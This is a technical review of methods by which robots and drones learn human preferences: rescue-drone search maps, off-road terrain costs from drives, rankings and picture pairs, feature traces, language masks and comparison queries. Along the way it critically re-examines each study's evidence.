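| 4 | 44.3% | 25.5% | 4.70 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 51.0% | 45.8% | 1.85 | 0.201 |
| **Average** | **57.6%** | **39.1%** | **3.58** | **0.232** |

The reported success figures are evidently shares of all runs, since every rescuer's figure corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 400. The paper instead defines the measure as the number of runs that found the victim divided by the number that did not. The abstract's "18% more victim finds" is a difference in percentage points, and in relative terms the planner found 47 per cent more victims.

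The planner did better than the baseline with each of the five rescuers' inputs, which is encouraging, but five people is a small sample, even with 2,000 runs. Ray and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement for each rescuer. For rescuer 5, the significance seems to depend on treating the baseline's 45.8 per cent as exact, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. A standard test that allows for chance in both sets of 400 runs gives about 0.14.

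The choice of rescuer affected success at least as much as the choice of planner. With the same planner, success ranged from 44 per cent with rescuer 4's map to 75 per cent with rescuer 1's. The simple baseline with rescuer 1's inputs found more victims than the new planner did with the inputs of rescuers 2, 4 or 5. The victims' positions came from a model based on the judgement of one expert, the squad's chief, so rescuer 1 may have done best because the two agreed most closely about where a lost fisherman goes. The rescuers and the chief all work for the same squad, and a real fisherman might do something none of them expects.

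It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the inferred map. Unlike the baseline, the planner tracks where the victim could still be. It also used more of the rescuers' inputs, because the baseline ignored priorities, avoid points and compass directions. Running the same planner with an empty map would have separated the effect of the map from that of the planning, but the paper reports no such test.

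The baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. The area is 44 cells by 59, and the drone can detect the victim from a neighbouring cell, so flying in lines three cells apart would bring it within range of every cell in a little over 900 moves. The drone starts with 1,000 units of battery, so if each move uses one unit, an ordinary sweep could cover nearly everything in a single flight. The baseline spends part of its battery on points and sketches first, but 39 per cent is still surprisingly low. Either its lines were closer together, or detecting the victim was not enough to count as a find.

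A flight of 1,000 moves would also be about 100 kilometres long. In the later trial with the ten experts, simulated flights ended after 50 moves. An exhaustive sweep is much less likely to succeed in a short flight, so a good map might matter more in practice than it did here.

On the other measure, reward per step, the planner beats the baseline by a factor of 15.4, which the abstract describes as "15 times more efficient guidance plans". But this measure scores both methods on the rescuer's inferred map, which the baseline never sees, and only the new planner tries to maximize the reward from it. The result shows that the planner follows the map well, but it is weak evidence of how good the search is. With rescuer 4's inputs, the planner collected 47 times as much reward per step as the baseline but found the victim in fewer than half the runs.

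### Thirty-four people and six traffic cones

In the simulations, the rescuers entered everything before take-off. A real operator hears new information during the flight and can change the map. The SAFARI (Search Autonomy For Aerial Robotic Intelligence) field test at the University of Colorado Boulder came closer to that situation, with people directing real drones.

According to Aerospace America, 34 people took part, half of whom had never operated a drone. In the scenario, a military aeroplane had collided with another aircraft and scattered radioactive debris. Six orange cones around the campus represented the debris. Darren Keralla, who leads a volunteer rescue team's drone unit and took part in July, had 40 minutes to find them using a tablet. Meanwhile, he had to avoid imaginary medical helicopters, deal with tasks meant to distract him from the camera, and listen to radio messages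 from mock ground teams for clues about the cones.

The software offered three levels of automation.

| Level | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Reward map | Marks places to go to or stay away from | Infers the rest of the map and plans the search |
| Waypoints | Sets a few points | Finds the best routes between them, for example along a trail network |
| Joystick | Steers the drone to look at something | Leaves the route to the person |

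Ray told the magazine that people liked being able to switch between levels. He also said that users who accessed the reward map had significantly more situational awareness, found more cones and thought the drone was less complex to operate. Keralla, who has flown about 75 real missions, found the cones and said the automation let him concentrate on the wider search.

These results are promising because they concern finding things, which the trial with the ten experts did not test. They are hard to assess, though, because the article doesn't give the number of cones found, a measure of situational awareness or the size of any difference. It also doesn't explain why only some participants used the reward map. If the researchers assigned it at random, the map probably helped. If participants could choose, those who were already coping well may have been more willing to try it, and they would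 have found more cones anyway.

The article is undated, but it says the test ran from June to August and mentions plans to submit the findings to a journal by January and to give the Boulder Emergency Squad a prototype tablet in mid-2026, so the test must have taken place in 2025. No paper on it seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the only evidence is what the researchers told a magazine. Ray also has a commercial interest in the approach, since he founded Odin Autonomy to sell a tablet whose software uses ideas from SAFARI. The RINAO paper, published in March 2026, still lists a test of that interface with a real aircraft as future work.

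## Off-road driving: terrain costs from driven routes, rankings and a preference setting

Unlike the search drone, which collects reward for visiting places, a ground vehicle usually has a destination, and the person's preferences concern the ground it crosses on the way. Engineers express these preferences as a *terrain cost*, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. The basic choice is between a short route over bad ground and a longer one over good ground. Researchers have taught vehicles to make this choice using driven routes, questionnaires, rankings and pairs of pictures.

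### Five questions and three driving styles

*PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PATH-Net, which recommends a route and a speed to a person driving an unmanned vehicle by remote control. The driver still steers, using a camera feed, but cannot see the vehicle directly or feel the slope.

The system divides a 10-metre by 10-metre square of ground into cells 10 centimetres wide. For each cell it combines the shape of the ground, measured by laser, with the camera image and the vehicle's speed, turning and tilt over the last three seconds. A neural network uses this data to produce five candidate cost maps and five candidate speed maps.

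The cost branch learns through maximum entropy IRL, which compares how often the human driver and a sample of planned routes pass through each cell, so nobody has to label the terrain.

The speed branch learns from the recorded speeds, which exist only along the driven line. Meng and colleagues copy each recorded speed to the cells within half a metre and train the network to reproduce these values. The network then estimates speeds for the rest of the square.

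The system applies the driver's preference only after the network has produced its candidates. The driver answers five questions, each on a scale from 1 to 5, about how confident they are in controlling the vehicle and about trading safety for efficiency. The total sets the preference to aggressive, neutral or conservative. In each cell, the system sorts the five candidates and combines them according to this setting, as in this example with invented candidates.

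| Setting | Rule for cost | Cost from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | Rule for speed | Speed from 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Average of all five | 0.40 | Highest | 1.1 |
| Neutral | Average of the three highest | 0.57 | Middle | 0.7 |
| Conservative | Highest | 0.90 | Lowest | 0.4 |

The setting therefore matters only where the candidates disagree. If all five give a patch of gravel a cost of 0.3, its cost stays at 0.3 whatever setting the driver chooses. A driver can use the setting to make the planner more cautious on doubtful ground, but not to tell it that grass is better than gravel. Any such preference has to come from the people whose drives trained the network.

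### Fifteen drivers on a hillside

The study took place on a hillside near Beijing with slopes of up to 30 degrees and ditches 10 to 20 centimetres deep. Drivers could choose a steep, direct route or a longer, gentler one. Fifteen people, who had practised remote driving for more than eight hours on average, each made 15 drives. Meng and colleagues trained the network on the 135 drives from nine people, and used the drives from three others for validation and from the remaining three for testing.

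They scored each recommended route by its average distance from the route the person had driven. They measured from each point on one route to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. Velociraptor and HDIF are earlier methods that do not account for the driver's preference.

| Method and setting | Distance from the aggressive driver's routes | Distance from the conservative driver's routes |
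|---|---|---|
| PATH-Net, aggressive | 0.17 m | 0.58 m |
| PATH-Net, neutral | 0.31 m | 0.29 m |
| PATH-Net, conservative | 0.61 m | 0.15 m |
| Velociraptor | 0.37 m | 0.36 m |
| HDIF | 0.39 m | 0.38 m |

With the right setting, the recommended route was within two cells of the driven one on average. With the wrong setting, it was further from the driven route than the routes from both earlier methods. The speed error was about 0.1 metres per second with the right setting and more than three times that with the wrong one. The benefit of personalization therefore depends on how well the questionnaire predicts a person's driving. A careful driver who gives bold answers would be better off with the neutral setting.

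The aggressive setting also produces routes closer to obstacles and higher recommended speeds than the conservative one. Conservative routes stayed at least 0.62 metres from obstacles on average, at a recommended 0.43 metres per second, while aggressive routes came within 0.18 metres at 1.07 metres per second.

As Meng and colleagues point out, the test group had only one driver of each style, so the distances of 0.17 and 0.15 metres each describe one person. They don't report the distances for the neutral test driver, although neutral was the most common style, with six of the 15 participants. All the drives took place on the same hillside, so the test covers PATH-Net's performance with new drivers but not on new terrain.

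Average NASA-TLX workload ratings fell from 34.7 without PATH-Net's recommendations to 22.2 with them. Frustration had the largest relative drop, from 31.0 to 11.6. Participants first rated how demanding they expected remote driving to be without recommendations, then looked at the recommendations and rated the same kind of task again. The second rating therefore measures how demanding they expected driving with recommendations to be. Everyone gave the ratings in the same order, so Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that the recommendations caused the drop.

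The workload figure also leaves out the effort of teaching the system. A new driver only has to answer five questions, but the nine people who supplied the training data each completed 15 drives, in addition to the hours of practice.

### Ranking kinds of ground

PATH-Net's questionnaire leaves out preferences between terrains, but a ranking can express them. *STERLING* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lets an operator rank the kinds of ground that a robot has already walked on.

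The robot, a four-legged Spot, first records how the ground looks and how it feels through vibration, joint movement and foot contact. A network then learns from these recordings, without terrain labels, to describe each half-metre patch of ground as a list of numbers, so that patches that look and feel alike get similar lists.

An algorithm then groups the patches into clusters, and a graphical interface shows the operator sample pictures from each. The operator ranks all the clusters from best to worst. The researchers then fit a *utility function*, a small network that turns a patch's description into a score consistent with the ranking. The terrain cost is exp(−utility), so a higher score means a lower cost.

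Ranking requires little input from the operator, since ordering eight clusters settles all 28 comparisons between pairs of them. An operator who changes their mind can rank the clusters again, and only the utility function needs refitting. Karnan and colleagues tested this on a site with a sidewalk, grass and bushes. The operator first preferred the sidewalk to the grass and then ranked the two equally, and the robot followed the current preference in all ten runs.

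The robot also succeeded in all 25 runs in five other places on a university campus, matching a version trained with terrain labels. However, the operator was the paper's first author, who knew the terrains well. The study doesn't show whether someone else could recognize a cluster from a few sample pictures, or how long the ranking would take.

A run counted as a failure if the robot missed its goal or crossed ground that ranked below everything on the operator's own route. This tests only the order of the preferences, so a robot that walked 200 metres around a single metre of grass would pass. A ranking also doesn't specify how much worse one terrain is than another. For sidewalk, grass and bushes, costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 fit the same ranking as costs of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but the robot will readily cut across a lawn with the first set and go a long way round with the second. Karnan and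 colleagues acknowledge that a ranking does not determine the costs, but say the approximation works well in practice. Their success measure could not have revealed errors in the strength of the preferences.

The operator also has to rank every kind of ground the robot may meet. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, adds a method called PATERN that estimates missing ranks from how the ground feels to the robot. If pebble pavement is new to the robot but feels like concrete, it gets the same rank as concrete. Karnan concedes that only the operator can say what the true preference is. The estimate is least reliable when the preference doesn't depend on how the ground feels. For example, Karnan mentions operators who want to protect flower beds, but a flower bed may feel the same to the robot as bare soil that the operator doesn't mind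 it crossing.

### Three pairs of pictures

*PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) removed the refitting step. The user supplies three pairs of small pictures of the ground, with the preferred one first in each pair. A network produces a cost map directly from these pairs and an overhead image of the surroundings. The pictures can show terrain that was not in the training data.

Mao and colleagues trained the network using a terrain classifier and about 950 images from a university campus. They chose an order for the terrains, calculated the cost map it implied, and drew three pairs consistent with the order. The network learned to predict the cost map from the image and the pairs. In the first phase of training, the first author chose only realistic orders, such as concrete, pebbles, grass, marble, bushes. Later phases used random orders and replaced some of the terrain with synthetic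 textures.

Without those later phases, the designer's preferences would have overridden the user's. When the researchers reversed the usual terrain order in familiar places, a network with only the first phase of training planned 60 per cent of its route over the least preferred group of terrains, compared with 8 per cent after all three phases. The designer's order still has some influence in the final version, because three pairs can fix the order of at most four terrains and the network fills in the rest from its training.

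On aerial maps of unfamiliar places, 82 per cent of PACER's planned routes lay on the most preferred group of terrains, against 61 per cent for STERLING. On familiar ground the two were about equal. Mao and colleagues also tested both on a wheeled robot, where PACER succeeded in 19 of 20 runs and STERLING in six, though STERLING had a perfect score in its own study. The wheeled robot viewed the ground from a different angle than the Spot that had collected the training data, and in many failures it only grazed the edge of bad terrain. STERLING gives each half-metre patch a single cost, so a patch that is half sidewalk and half grass gets an intermediate cost. Three of PACER's four authors had also worked on STERLING, so they had little reason to set it up badly.

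PACER's input contains no more information than a ranking does about how strongly a person prefers one terrain to another. In the training data the costs are always equally spaced, so with five terrains they are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Gravel costs 0.25 more than grass if it comes directly after grass, and 0.75 more if two other terrains come between them, even though the person may feel the same about grass and gravel in both cases.

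### When a detour is worth it

SPACER, which Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, adds a strength α between 0 and 1 to each pair. The user clicks on two spots in an image, says which is better and sets the strength. There is no fixed number of pairs. For a person who prefers grass to gravel, the strength determines the costs through

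(α + 1)/2 = exp(c_gravel) / (exp(c_grass) + exp(c_gravel))

The right-hand side is the noisy choice model for two options with β = 1, written with costs instead of rewards. It gives the probability of choosing grass. Solving for the difference between the costs gives

c_gravel − c_grass = ln((1 + α)/(1 − α))

Suppose a robot can cross 10 metres of gravel or go around it on 20 metres of grass, and grass costs 1 per metre. The detour costs 20 at any preference strength.

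| Strength of "grass over gravel" | Probability of choosing grass | Cost of gravel per metre | Cost of the direct route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.41 | 14.1 | Gravel |
| 0.4 | 70% | 1.85 | 18.5 | Gravel |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.10 | 21.0 | Grass |
| 0.8 | 90% | 3.20 | 32.0 | Grass |

The order is the same in every row, but the best route changes at a strength of about 0.46. An operator who could give only the order would get one of these routes without choosing it.

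Even the strength does not determine the route, because it fixes only the difference between two costs. If grass costs 3 per metre instead of 1, the detour costs 60. At a strength of 0.8 the direct route now costs 52, so the robot crosses the gravel. The user has entered the same preference, but the base cost of each metre has changed, and none of the pairs specifies that cost. In their experiments, Mao and colleagues rescaled every cost map so that its lowest and highest values matched the true ones. A user in the field would have no true values to supply, so a designer would have to choose the scale.

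It is also unclear what people would mean by the number. The paper describes it both as the strength of a preference and as the user's certainty, and these can differ. A driver may be sure that grass is slightly better than gravel. If the driver enters a high value to express that certainty, the robot will make long detours for a benefit the driver hardly cares about. The wording of the interface might prevent this mistake, but the researchers did not test SPACER with users. The PACER paper had also left the ease of giving preferences to future work.

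For the experiments, the researchers generated preferences from known costs. On seven aerial maps, they kept the order of the terrains fixed and varied the strengths. They measured *regret*, which is how much more the planned route costs than the best one under the true costs. SPACER had lower regret than PACER on five of the seven maps.

SPACER's advantage depends on one map. Average regret across all seven maps was 8.0 for SPACER and 15.5 for PACER, but PACER's regret on one map was 72. Without that map, SPACER averages 8.1 and PACER 6.2. SPACER also differs from PACER in its image network, its training data and the number of pairs it accepts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the strengths. The arithmetic of the detour is a better reason to ask about strength than these results are.

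### What has to happen before one user's input can be small

All four systems need very little from a new user because somebody has already collected data or trained a network.

| Method | Input from a new user | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| PATH-Net | Five questionnaire answers | 135 drives by nine trained people, and a pretrained image network |
| STERLING | One ranking of the terrain clusters | 160 minutes of recordings on eight terrains |
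| PACER | Three ordered pairs of pictures | About 950 images, about 800 small pictures of each terrain, a terrain classifier and 14 synthetic textures |
| SPACER | Any number of pairs, each with a strength | 12 terrain images and a pretrained image network |

SPACER seems to need the least preparation because most of it was already done when its image network was trained. The network comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a vast number of pictures from the internet. It could already represent natural images well, so Mao and colleagues could combine 12 terrain images into as many artificial landscapes as they liked.

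A system can also learn from a few minutes of driving without earlier data of this kind, if something else identifies the terrain. In *Learning Autonomy*, Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on about five minutes of one person's driving in a simulator. At each moment, the planner has 21 possible turning rates to choose from. For each one, it calculates how much of the path ahead would lie on mud, rock, water or impassable ground, and how close the vehicle would stay to its planned route. A classifier then predicts which turning rate the person would choose. This method copies the driver's choices directly, without inferring a reward.

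The driver had chosen only between terrains adjacent in the order mud, rock, water, impassable. In the tests, the planner also chose correctly when it met three terrains at once. But the simulator had labelled every pixel of the camera image, so the planner did not need to learn what mud looks like. RINAO has a similar advantage, since its trails and streams come from a geographic database.

The kind of preparation also affects which users a system can serve. STERLING's recordings contain information about the ground but no preferences, so they are equally useful for an operator with unusual preferences. PATH-Net, by contrast, learned from drives that reflect the preferences of nine people. If a botanist wanted the vehicle to stay off moss, which those nine people did not avoid, none of PATH-Net's three settings would protect it. With STERLING, the botanist could rank moss last, but only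 if the algorithm had given moss its own cluster instead of grouping it with another terrain such as grass.

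## Teaching the robot a feature it lacks

More input does not help the system learn about the rescue experts' peaks and ridges, or the botanist's moss, if it cannot represent those features. Suppose an operator wants the drone to search ridges and places ten visit points along a ridge that also has a trail. RINAO attributes the choice of points to the trail, so the drone then favours trails in the valleys too. Ray and colleagues suggest adding elevation data, which would help with ridges but not with other features that nobody thought to list.

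Deep IRL doesn't need a list of features, because a neural network learns the reward directly from the *raw state*, such as the coordinates of every joint and object. But a network this flexible can fit a few demonstrations with many different rewards. If someone guides a robot arm around a laptop, the network may learn to reward curved paths rather than distance from the laptop.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the person teach the missing feature separately. Its method, FERL, then needs only one correction to give the feature a weight.

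### Detecting an unexplained correction

In their example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and the person pushes the arm aside. The robot has features for its height above the table and the angle of the cup, but none for the laptop. It must first work out whether the push concerns a feature it already has.

The test uses the noisy choice model. Designers usually fix β, the person's reliability, but here the software estimates it along with the weights. A low estimate means the push looks nearly random in terms of the known features, so if the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

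Suppose the only known feature is closeness to the table, which equals 1 on a low path, 0 on a middle one and −1 on a high one. Its weight is either 1 or −1, and β is 0, 1 or 5, all equally likely at first.

| Path after the push | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 31% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Middle | 57% | 42% | 1% | 0.5 |

The middle path is not the best under either weight, so a reliable person would hardly ever choose it. With a threshold of 1, a push to the low path updates the weight, and a push to the middle path starts the teaching.

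A clumsy push also produces a low β, so the robot may ask for a new feature when the person only slipped. The test can also miss a feature that coincides with a known one. The ten points on the ridge fit a preference for trails, so the test would not flag a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues took the test from earlier work, and their experiments measure only the steps that follow it.

### From a movement to a feature

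A *feature trace* is a movement from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, the person places the robot's arm above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels safe. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, argues against asking people for a number at each position instead, because the robot would need too many numbers and people are unreliable at giving them.

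The training data comes from the order of the states. Each state should have more of the feature than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. A neural network gives each state s a feature value φ(s) between 0 and 1, and training makes these comparisons as probable as possible under

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

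This is the noisy choice model with feature values in place of rewards, so a small wobble in the wrong direction does little harm. Further comparisons treat all traces as having the same starting value and the same ending value, which puts them on a common scale. When a trace cannot run from the feature's full strength to zero, the person can rate its two ends from 0 to 10.

The 741 comparisons provide much less information than 741 separate answers would, because they all come from one trace. Bobu and colleagues point out that ten copies of a trace are no better than one. They advise starting traces at different heights and moving away in different directions.

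The order of the states also does not determine the shape of the feature. Suppose a trace has three states, and the network gives the first a value of 1 and the last a value of 0. If this were the only trace, the network would fit it best by giving the middle state 0.5, whether that state is 5 or 25 centimetres from the laptop. How quickly the feature falls with distance may therefore depend on how quickly the person moved the arm. This matters when the robot must trade distance from the laptop against height above the table, just as a ranking of terrains does not determine how long a detour is worth making.

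After training, the robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it could not explain. Written for rewards instead of costs, the update is

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on the corrected path − feature total on the original path)

If the laptop feature sums to 6 along the original path and 1 along the corrected path, and α is 0.2, the weight goes from 0 to −1. The robot then plans a path that avoids the laptop. The size of the weight depends on how far the person pushed and on α, which the designer chooses.

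### Ten traces against ten demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues first tested whether traces produce accurate features. An expert who knew the algorithm guided a seven-joint physical arm through 20 traces for each of four features and 40 for each of two harder ones. The researchers then compared the learned features with the true ones in 10,000 random states, many far from any trace. The network reproduced most features well from ten traces, but it learned only the general shape of one that penalized passing between two objects.

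However, when the network received both the 27 position coordinates and the nine numbers describing the hand's rotation, it learned accidental correlations. The researchers therefore gave it either the positions or the rotation, depending on the feature, so part of each feature came from someone who already knew which inputs mattered. They also tried a rule that chooses between the two automatically, which was right about 85 per cent of the time.

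For the comparison with deep maximum entropy IRL, they withheld one feature in each of three tasks.

| Task | Known feature that matters | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance from the table | Horizontal distance from the laptop |
| 2 | Horizontal distance from the laptop | Distance from the table |
| 3 | Distance from the table | Distance from a person, with more room needed in front than at the side |

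The true reward weighted the two features equally. Both methods also had a feature for the cup's angle, which they had to learn to ignore because it did not matter in these tasks. FERL learned from up to ten traces plus pushes. IRL learned from up to ten complete demonstrations, which the researchers chose to be varied and informative. The demonstrations averaged 61 states, so IRL had more data points.

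FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error fell as the number of traces grew, while IRL's showed no such trend and depended more on which demonstrations it received. Paths planned with FERL's reward between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions also scored better under the true reward than those planned with IRL's.

The advantage was much smaller for the paths than for the reward. The published test statistics imply that the choice of method explains about 36 per cent of the variation in reward error, after allowing for the task and the amount of data. For the paths, it explains only about 2.5 per cent of the variation left after allowing for the task. A likely reason is that the reward error includes errors at many arm positions that no sensible path would visit, and these do no harm until the robot has to work somewhere new.

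The comparison also assumes that somebody knows which feature is missing. Every trace concerned that feature, whereas IRL had to discover from complete demonstrations that a feature was missing. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), by other researchers, reported a less favourable result for FERL. A simulated human taught a real robot and gave FERL ten traces for each missing feature, but the paper's own method still did better whenever a feature was missing.

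### Twelve people and a simulated arm

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people who were new to FERL to teach the three missing features. Because of the pandemic, the participants used a cursor to drag a simulated arm instead of working with the robot. They practised on another feature and saw what the network had learned from it. They then gave ten traces for each missing feature, and experts supplied everything else.

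| Step | Expert experiments | Study with 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Expert, physical arm | Participants, simulated arm |
| Pushes that set the weight | Expert, physical arm | Expert data |
| Demonstrations for IRL | Expert, physical arm | Expert data |
| Paths planned with the learned reward | Computed | Not tested |

The participants' features were much closer in quality to the experts' features than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than those from IRL, even though IRL used expert demonstrations on the physical arm.

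In a survey partly based on NASA-TLX, participants tended to agree that they understood how their traces affected the feature and that they had taught it successfully. The evidence that teaching took little time or effort and caused little stress was weaker. Several participants blamed the software, and one wrote that "the interface makes it difficult to give those exact traces". No participants gave demonstrations, so the study cannot show whether traces or demonstrations are less work.

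All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a real robot away may know only that its path feels wrong. Bobu and colleagues expect people to struggle to teach abstract features such as comfort.

In the 2022 extension, the person teaches every feature from scratch and then gives demonstrations to set the weights. This method beat deep IRL most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

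### A trace or a sketch

A ridge sketched in RINAO becomes a feature immediately, with no training, but the next ridge needs another sketch.

A feature learned from traces can apply to situations the traces didn't cover. When Bobu and colleagues varied the laptop's position during training, the learned feature also worked for a position not in the traces. Similarly, an operator could drag a finger from several ridge crests down into the valleys, and the resulting feature might pick out ridges across the whole map.

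FERL could learn to recognize ridges in general only if its network received elevation data. Given only map coordinates, the network would learn where those particular ridges are, which a user could show with less effort by sketching them. FERL therefore still depends on a designer to list the network's inputs, though a complete list of raw measurements is easier to make than a complete list of features.

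The sketch is better for a hasty search of one valley, but the traces would be worth the work if later searches reused the feature. Sketches also handle sharp boundaries better, such as the edge of a no-fly area, which Bobu and colleagues say would be cumbersome to teach with traces.

### Using language to say what matters

A sentence can supply some of the information that a trace would. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The demonstrations show how to move, and the instructions identify which parts of the raw state matter.

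In the task, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is 19 numbers giving the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the table, laptop and person. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For the laptop instruction, the correct *mask* keeps the six numbers for the positions of the hand and laptop and marks the other 13 as irrelevant.

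A neural network then learns the reward by maximum entropy IRL. During training, the software adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalizes the network if the reward changes, so the network learns to ignore the person's position when the instruction is about the laptop. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but a mistake in the mask would then remove information needed to compute the reward. With the penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still override a wrong mask.

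People also give incomplete instructions. If the instruction is only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the intended instruction 76 per cent of the time.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that are relevant | Share of relevant numbers that are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
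| Completed by the language model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Hwang and colleagues state that completing the instructions improved every measure, but the model found a slightly smaller share of the relevant numbers afterward. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant.

In simulation, the researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL did well with five demonstrations per preference, and a method that used the instructions without masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Both had first trained on 40 other preferences, with up to ten demonstrations for each, so learning from a new user's small input again relies on a lot of earlier data.

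For the physical test, two experts guided a real arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The rewards trained in simulation were then used, without further training, to choose paths from the test set. Regret was 45 per cent lower with Masked IRL than with the unmasked method, and 59 per cent lower with perfect masks. More accurate masks would therefore help. No novices took part, so the study gives little evidence of how well ordinary instructions would work.

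A mask could also solve FERL's problem of choosing between positions and rotation, since "keep the cup upright" concerns rotation. But a mask cannot add a missing measurement, so it will not help with "Stay away from my phone" if the state does not include the phone's position.

Two papers from October 2026 also separate what matters from how much it matters. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, spoken or written corrections change the list of features, and demonstrations set their weights. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* lets the person move an object while the robot's path stays fixed, so the correction must concern that object.

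### Features that the demonstrations neglected

A robot can give the wrong weight to a feature already on its list because the person paid no attention to that feature while demonstrating. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for such features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Someone who carries a cup past a laptop several times may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at very different distances. More demonstrations of the same kind could not show whether the distance doesn't matter to this person or whether keeping the cup upright took all their attention.

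The robot therefore names the feature in a sentence and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. To judge what counts as a lot of variation, the software simulates paths that pursue the feature and paths that ignore it. In simulation and in a study with a physical arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with comparison queries, because a person who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again. Both methods need the feature to be on a list of candidates, which a language model can write from a description of the task. For a mountain search, the model would probably list ridges, but the planner would still need elevation data to find them.

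## Asking the person questions: demonstrations combined with comparisons and yes-or-no answers

In the rescue trial, the experts chose one flight from each of 12 pairs, but the researchers used their answers only to test the rewards the two methods had inferred. A system can also pick the pairs itself and update the weights after each answer.

Choosing between two paths is usually easier than demonstrating a good one, but a choice provides at most one *bit* of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. DemPref therefore starts with demonstrations and follows them with comparison queries. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) improved how it chooses its questions.

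### A first belief from demonstrations

DemPref assumes a linear reward whose weight vector w has a length of 1 or less. At first, all such vectors are equally likely. After demonstrations with feature totals Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, the belief about the weights is

b(w) ∝ exp(β w·(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + …))

DemPref bases its first belief on the noisy choice model but omits the normalizer, which favours weights that make every path valuable. After one demonstration of the earlier trail route (trail, trail, stream), the most probable weights for trail and stream are (0.92, 0.39), whereas with the normalizer they would be (0.71, −0.71). A rough first belief is acceptable as long as DemPref's questions later correct it.

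Each answer to a comparison query then updates this belief by Bayes' rule, with the noisy choice model giving the probability of the answer.

### Choosing the most informative question

Bıyık and colleagues pick the query with the highest expected *information gain*:

gain(Q) = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, it is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. Because people's choices are noisy, some of that uncertainty would remain even if the robot knew the weights, and the formula subtracts this part.

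Suppose two weight vectors for trail and stream remain, (1, 0) and (0, −1). They are equally likely, and flights over the earlier trail and stream routes cannot distinguish between them. The robot can now ask about any two flights of three cells each, with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1.

| Question | Chooses the first flight if (1, 0) | Chooses the first flight if (0, −1) | Robot's uncertainty | Uncertainty if the weights were known | Information gain |
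|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail route or stream route? | 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Trail or meadow? | 94% | 50% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Trail beside a stream, or meadow? | 94% | 6% | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| One stretch of meadow or another? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best question is whether the person would choose a trail beside a stream, where every cell counts as both trail and stream, or a meadow. Someone who likes trails will probably choose the trail, and someone who dislikes streams will probably choose the meadow. If the person chooses the trail, the probability of (1, 0) rises from 50 to 94 per cent.

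### Why a question must be easy to answer

Palan and colleagues used an older criterion, *volume removal*, which favors questions whose answers are equally likely under the current belief. It rates the last two questions in the table equally highly, although the person would answer the one about the two stretches of meadow at random. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same path twice is among the best under volume removal and among the worst under information gain.

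They give the example of a car learning how fast its owner wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would halve the range if the owner could tell the difference. This question has low information gain because the answer would be nearly random whatever speed the owner prefers, so the method needs no separate rule against difficult questions.

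In the noisy choice model, a choice is difficult only if the two paths have similar rewards. But people may also struggle when the paths differ in speed, height and distance from an obstacle at once, even if one is clearly better overall. A participant in the 2019 trial found it hard to work out what the comparisons were about, and wanted the system to indicate, for example, which path avoided a collision better.

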